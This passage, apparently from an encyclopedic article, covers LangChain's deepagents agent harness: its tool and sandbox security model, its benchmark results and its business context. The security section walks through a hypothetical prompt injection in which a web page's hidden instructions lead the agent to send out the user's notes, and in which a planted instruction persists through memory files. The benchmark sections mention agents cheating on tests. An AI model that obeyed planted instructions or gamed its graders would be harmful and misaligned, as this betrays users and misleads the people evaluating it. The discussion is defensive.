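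Developers can now attach tools to a skill. The tenants' agent, for example, could have a housing statistics skill that includes a tool for querying a national database. The program adds the tool's description to the conversation only after the agent opens the skill, and keeps it in the same place on later calls. The text before it stays identical, so providers that cache the beginning of a prompt do not have to process that text again. This works only with models that accept new tools in the middle of a conversation. LangChain added support for this with Anthropic and OpenAI models in version 1.5 of its main library.

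In LangChain's own tests, skills about its libraries raised Claude Code's score on tasks involving those libraries from 29 to 95 percent. The comparison was with an agent that had no such instructions, so it does not measure the benefit of loading them on demand.

### Trusting the model and limiting its tools

LangChain describes its security position as "trust the LLM". The agent may do anything its tools allow, so developers should set limits in the tools and the sandbox instead of relying on the model to restrain itself. For example, the model may fail to follow an instruction not to open a password file, but it can't open the file if no tool can reach it.

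Since version 0.5.2, developers have been able to write rules about which files an agent may read or change. The program checks the rules in order and applies the first that matches. If none matches, it allows the operation. A developer who wants to confine an agent to `/workspace/` therefore needs a rule that allows that folder, followed by one that denies everything else.

These rules govern only the built-in file tools. An agent that can run shell commands can use one to print a forbidden file, so LangChain does not apply the rules to sandboxes. Shell commands don't always run in a sandbox. In *Bonus*, the security module of a deepagents tutorial, learners review earlier exercises in which the agent's root-folder setting did not stop it from reaching a system file outside that folder, and its shell commands ran on the real machine.

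Version 0.4 added connections to the sandbox providers Modal, Daytona and Runloop. The whole agent can run inside the sandbox, or it can run on the developer's server and send only its commands to the sandbox. LangChain's *Deep Agents v0.4* recommends the second arrangement because it keeps the keys for model providers and other services outside the sandbox, so the agent's commands cannot read them.

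Human approval covers actions that a sandbox cannot make safe. The developer lists the tools that need permission, and LangGraph pauses the run when the model calls one of them. A person can then approve the call, change its inputs or give the agent further guidance. Kennedy's draft threat model for the project, *docs*, names this as the primary security control. It protects only the tools on the list, and it depends on people continuing to read requests carefully after they have seen many of them. LangChain's main library now has a beta feature in which a separate model classifies tool calls and blocks those it judges risky. This spares people some interruptions but again relies on a model's judgement.

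Attackers can still reach the agent through web pages. A page about holiday lets in Lisbon could contain hidden instructions to send the user's notes to a certain address. The model receives these instructions in the same context window as the real request and may follow them. If the agent has a tool for sending email, a sandbox would protect the developer's machine but not the notes. Even a tool that only fetches pages can leak information, because the agent can include it in the web address it requests. Snyk's *deepagents* (2026), a security audit of a guide to the package, flagged web pages as a risk because the guide's examples feed raw web content to the agent, but it did not demonstrate an attack.

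Such an attack could continue long after the agent read the page, because agents can update their own memory files, and a planted instruction saved there would be loaded again in later conversations. A rule that denies changes to those files would prevent this, but the agent could then no longer learn preferences by itself.

Limits in the tools also have to work as intended. In June 2026, two disclosures concerned software that deepagents is built on. One of them, GitHub's security advisory *LangChain* (2026), describes a file-search tool that checked the folder where a search began but not always the location of the files it found. A search pattern or a link could therefore lead to files outside the permitted folder. Some access checks also compared only the beginning of a path, so permission for a folder called `/data/rent` would also have allowed access to `/data/rent-private`. LangChain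 fixed these flaws in version 1.3.9 of its main library and had no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

The other disclosure concerned LangGraph. The Hacker News (2026) reported three flaws, since patched, and said attackers could combine some of them to run their own code on a server. One flaw let an attacker alter database queries in the component that stores checkpoints in SQLite, a small database. In mid-October 2026, PyPI Stats listed 0.7.26 as the latest version of deepagents, with no known vulnerabilities. Anyone running it also has to keep LangChain and LangGraph up to date.

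## How deepagents has performed and who uses it

LangChain's best-documented tests of deepagents use a coding agent built on the package. The agent works in a command line, so the company could run it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark for command-line agents. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes 89 tasks inspired by problems from real work. In one, the agent has to find the best move in a chess position, and in another it has to modernise a COBOL program, which can take more than 100 tool calls. A script scores the outcome of each task as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.

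### Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0

*Evaluating Deep Agents CLI on Terminal Bench 2.0* (Trivedy and Yurtsev, December 2025) reports two runs of the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent solved 40 tasks in one run and 36 in the other with the same setup. LangChain put the average about level with Claude Code's score but acknowledged "considerable sampling variance". Because identical runs differed by four tasks, the comparison could only have revealed a large difference between the two agents.

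Two months later, Trivedy (2026) reported in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* that changing only the harness raised the score of a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, from 52.8 to 66.5 percent. The gain of 13.7 points, or about 12 tasks, moved the agent from just outside the top 30 on the leaderboard into the top five.

| Model and setup | Score | Tasks solved out of 89 |
|---|---|---|
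| Claude Sonnet 4.5, first run | 44.9% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, second run | 40.4% | 36 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, default harness | 52.8% | 47 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, highest reasoning effort throughout | 53.9% | 48 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, second-highest effort throughout | 63.6% | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, final harness with mixed effort | 66.5% | 59.2 |

The last two scores don't correspond to a whole number of tasks, so they are probably averages over several runs.

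### What LangChain changed

LangChain calls this kind of work harness engineering. For each round of changes, a group of agents looked for errors in the LangSmith records of earlier runs. A main agent combined their findings into suggestions, which a person could review.

In the most common failure, the model wrote a solution, reread its code, approved it and stopped without running it. Trivedy added instructions to plan, build, test the result against the original request, and fix what failed. The model did not always do this unprompted, so middleware also intercepted the agent before it finished and reminded it to check its work.

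Other middleware gave the model information it would otherwise have had to find. At the start of a run, it mapped the surrounding folders and looked for installed tools such as Python, which Chase describes as the developer pushing context to the model. During the run, it warned the model how much time was left, because the tasks have strict time limits and models are bad at estimating time.

The harness also counted how often the agent edited each file, because in some runs the model had tried more than ten small variations of the same broken approach. After a set number of edits, the harness added a suggestion to reconsider, which the model could ignore. Trivedy expects such guardrails to become unnecessary as models improve, much as Lance Martin expected of the structure in Open Deep Research.

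Finally, Trivedy varied the model's reasoning effort by stage. GPT-5.2-Codex has four effort settings, and the agent ran out of time on many tasks when it used the highest one throughout. The final version used the highest setting for planning and the last check, and the second-highest for building.

### How much of the gain came from the harness

The gain is probably not due to chance alone, since it is three times the difference between the two December runs. However, those runs used another model, and two runs give only a rough idea of the usual variation. The evidence that mixing reasoning levels helps is much weaker. Mixing them beat using the second-highest level throughout by less than three tasks, which is smaller than the difference between the two identical December runs. Trivedy also found no large differences between ways of dividing the effort.

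The reasoning setting may explain much of the improvement. Lowering it from the highest level to the next added 9.7 points, or almost nine tasks. Trivedy does not give the setting used for the 52.8 percent baseline. If it was the highest, this one-line code change could account for most of the gain. Separate scores for the checklist, the folder map and the edit counter would settle this, but there are none.

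Some of the changes also suit the benchmark better than everyday programming. Trivedy notes that real coding work usually has no strict time limits, so the time warnings would help less there. The instructions also told the model that automated tests would grade its code and that it should follow the task's file paths exactly.

Another problem is that LangChain chose the changes by studying failures on the same 89 tasks it then used to measure the improvement. Trivedy warned that changes fitted too closely to one task can harm others, but gave no score on tasks the team had kept out of the process. The result is good evidence that the harness and settings can matter a great deal for a given model on a given set of tasks, but it is unknown how much of the gain would carry over to other programming work.

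LangChain used a stricter method in April 2026. In *Better Harness*, Trivedy calls agents "famous cheaters" because an automatic improvement process will fit the harness to whatever tests it is given. To prevent this, the team groups the tests by the behaviour they measure and holds some back from each group. The process proposes changes using only the remaining tests, and the team then measures the finished harness on the held-back tests. People also review the changes, and often find instructions that fit only the tests used for tuning and waste tokens elsewhere.

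In a small trial, LangChain gave the process five tests for tuning and held back 14. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 9 to 13 of the 14, and GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, improved from 7 to 13. Almost all of the gain came from better follow-up questions, helped by instructions such as "Do not ask for details the user already supplied." On the eight tests of choosing tools, Sonnet stayed at 7 and GLM-5 rose from 6 to 7. These results suggest that harness changes can carry over to unseen tests of the same kind. The trial did not cover the coding tasks of February, and with so few tests, the size of the effect is uncertain.

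### Terminal-Bench since February 2026

Newer models soon beat the February score of 66.5 percent without any of LangChain's tuning. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, an outside comparison by Vals AI, ran every listed model in Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's developers. In its last update on 4 June 2026, before it was archived, GPT-5.5 came first with 73.20 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 70.04 and Opus 4.7 with 68.54.

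The top entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard date from May and June 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 5.2 points higher in OpenAI's Codex CLI harness (83.4 percent) than in the Terminus 2 harness (78.2 percent). Claude 5 Fable scored 2.7 points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, which is within the margins of error. These are independent signs that the harness still matters, but the differences are much smaller than the 13.7 points LangChain reported. Terminus 2 is also a working agent, not an untuned baseline. The benchmark has since moved to version 3.0, which runs the grading program in a separate container to give agents fewer ways to cheat.

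### Harness profiles

Models from different companies learn different conventions during training. For instance, OpenAI's Codex models work best with the `apply_patch` editing tool, but deepagents originally gave every model a tool called `edit_file`. A harness profile stores the settings that suit one model or provider: additions to the system prompt, tool names and descriptions, tools to leave out, and extra middleware. According to LangChain's *Profiles*, deepagents applies these settings whenever a developer selects a matching model, and the rest of the code doesn't have to change.

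*Tuning Deep Agents to Work Well with Different Models* (Trivedy and Daugherty, 2026) introduced the first profiles in April. The Codex profile swapped in `apply_patch`, renamed the command tool and added an instruction for the model to decide which files it needed and then read them all at once. The Claude Opus profile changed only the instructions, for example by adding one to run tests before claiming that they pass.

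LangChain tested the profiles on a selection of harder tasks from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools and follows instructions over several turns of a conversation. GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 33 to 53 percent and Claude Opus 4.7's from 43 to 53 percent. The changes came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published prompting guides, so there was less risk of fitting them to the test than in February. But LangChain didn't report how many tasks or runs it used. Runkle later described the results in the announcement of version 0.6 as gains "across tau2-bench", although the team had tested only some of its tasks.

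Profiles also need updating. Runkle noted in July that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all rewritten their prompting guides as their models improved. A profile based on an old guide can limit a newer model's performance.

### The tests with Nemotron 3 Ultra

An NVIDIA tutorial for developers explains how to make a profile for Nemotron 3 Ultra, the chip maker's open model. It starts with a failed test in which the model had to find the last line with text in a long file. The file-reading tool returned the first 100 lines, which contained only the letter x, and the model answered "x" without reading further. The correct answer, "opal-fox-91", was later in the file.

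The repair is middleware that counts the lines in each result. If the count reaches the limit, it adds a note saying that the file probably continues and where to start reading next. The three file-reading tests that had failed then passed. On LangChain's full set of 127 tests, the average number passed rose from 94 to 96, or from 74 to 76 percent. The gain was smaller than three probably because results on other tests varied randomly, and NVIDIA advises developers to run both versions several times because of this variation.

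The tutorial automates the same procedure. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, reads the failed run and proposes a change, but it can only write to the profile file. The program keeps the change if the test passes three times in a row, then reruns all the tests to check for new failures. NVIDIA recommends general repairs, like the note about unread lines. Explaining "incident alert" to the model because one test used the phrase would more likely help only with that test.

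LangChain and NVIDIA made much larger claims when they announced their collaboration in July 2026. LangChain (2026) reported that Nemotron with a tuned harness achieved an overall score of 0.86 at a cost of $4.48, compared with $43.48 for the model with the next closest performance. NVIDIA said this matched the best closed models on business tasks at a tenth of the cost, and that every gain came from the harness because nobody had retrained the model.

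Neither announcement gives the score before tuning, so the only improvement the companies quantified is the tutorial's gain of two tests. That gain came from one repair, and the full profile may have achieved more. The companies also do not explain how the 0.86 relates to the tutorial's much lower 76 percent. The low cost may mostly reflect the price of running Nemotron, which the harness does not set. As in February, LangChain found the weaknesses to fix by studying runs of the same tests on which it reported the result. Both companies gain from a favourable comparison, because NVIDIA wants developers to use its models and chips, and LangChain wants them to use its harness and testing service.

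### Who uses deepagents

By 6 June 2026, about ten months after LangChain created the deepagents repository, Ecosyste.ms had recorded 3,384 forks and 23,962 stars, about three and a half times as many stars as OpenGPTs had in its last count. NVIDIA quoted 200 million downloads a month in July, and Nexithon Technologies' *LangChain Raised $300M at a $3B Valuation* (2026) gave 350 million in November, but these figures are less informative because they cover all of LangChain's open-source software, including much older libraries.

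NVIDIA packaged deepagents in a "blueprint", a set of software that companies can adapt. The blueprint consists of Nemotron, NVIDIA's OpenShell (which runs the agent in a sandbox under set rules) and Deep Agents Code (LangChain's command-line coding agent). The consulting firm EY is building a practice to help clients deploy the software. NVIDIA also named Abridge, Amdocs and Box as companies adding specialised agents to their products, but did not say which of those agents use deepagents.

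In August, LangChain's *Toyota Scales Enterprise AI with Deep Agents and LangSmith* reported that Toyota North America had more than 50 agents in production and had cut the time to deliver one from six months to four days. LangChain is Toyota's supplier, and its article credits the two products together. The developer Geert Baeke, a more independent source, wrote in *Deep Agents from zero* (2026) that he now builds most of his agents with deepagents.

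Programmers can also use the design without LangChain's code. CloudWeGo offers its own version in Go in Eino, its library for building agents. In its example, a main agent receives a question about a spreadsheet and gives the calculations to a sub-agent that writes Python and the web search to another.

### Cost, complexity and dependence on LangChain

CloudWeGo also acknowledges drawbacks. Planning and sub-agents need extra model calls, which take time and money, and the result can be worse than with a simple loop if the main agent divides a task badly. Writing a to-do list every time may do harm on simple tasks. Having one model plan, delegate and act requires a stronger model than separating planning from execution, and it makes the instructions harder to tune. LangChain reduced some of this cost with the cuts in version 0.7.

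The package works with models from different providers but depends on LangChain's libraries. Its main function, `create_deep_agent`, returns a LangGraph graph. Baeke welcomes this because developers can still apply everything they know about LangGraph. A team without that experience has to understand three layers of software when something goes wrong. Any team that switched to another harness would need to rewrite its custom middleware.

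Developers also have to allow for change. Version 0.7 removed the built-in prompt and to-do list from the default setup. LangChain's package listing for *deepagents 0.7.1* (2026) still classed the software as beta at the end of July, although the README described it as ready for production.

### LangSmith and the hosted version

Deutscher explains in *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* (2026) that LangChain gives deepagents away and earns its money from LangSmith. Investors valued the company at $3 billion in November 2026, in a funding round led by Alphabet's CapitalG. More than 7,000 organisations use LangSmith, according to EconoTimes' *LangChain Secures $300 Million Series C at $3 Billion Valuation* (2026), but LangChain has not disclosed its revenue. Nexithon Technologies regards the free libraries as a way to attract customers to LangSmith, which must compete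 with agent tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft. The tests above serve the same purpose, since LangChain used LangSmith to find the failures and advertises it at the end of its posts about the results.

Managed Deep Agents links the free package to the paid service more directly. It entered private beta in May 2026 and public beta in August. In *Introducing Managed Deep Agents*, Moreira (2026) describes an agent as a folder in which only the file defining the agent is required. Developers can add other files, such as one that schedules the agent to run every morning or one that lets it answer questions in Slack. A single command sends the folder to LangSmith, which runs the agent, stores its conversations and supplies a sandbox if needed. LangChain says the code for Content Studio, one of its own agents, shrank by about 80 percent after it moved to Managed Deep Agents.

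The hosted service uses the same harness as the open package. With the open package, developers run the agent themselves and choose the server and storage. They can use any model that supports tool calls, including one on their own computers, and the MIT licence lets them change and sell the software. The file tools, sub-agents, skills and checkpoints work without a LangSmith account. Developers have to build the services around the agent or find them elsewhere, such as schedules, user log-ins, the Slack connection and a way to search the records of past runs.

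A company that left the hosted version would need to copy its agent's long-term memory and instructions out of LangSmith, where staff can edit the instructions without changing the original files. It would also need to replace the services that LangSmith had provided. The code should be easier to move, because the tools are ordinary Python functions and the agent definition accepts mostly the same settings as `create_deep_agent`. Moreira (2026), in *Managed Deep Agents is now in Public Beta*, advises teams that need direct control over storage or their own log-in system to use LangSmith's general hosting service, and teams that want to operate everything themselves to run the open package.
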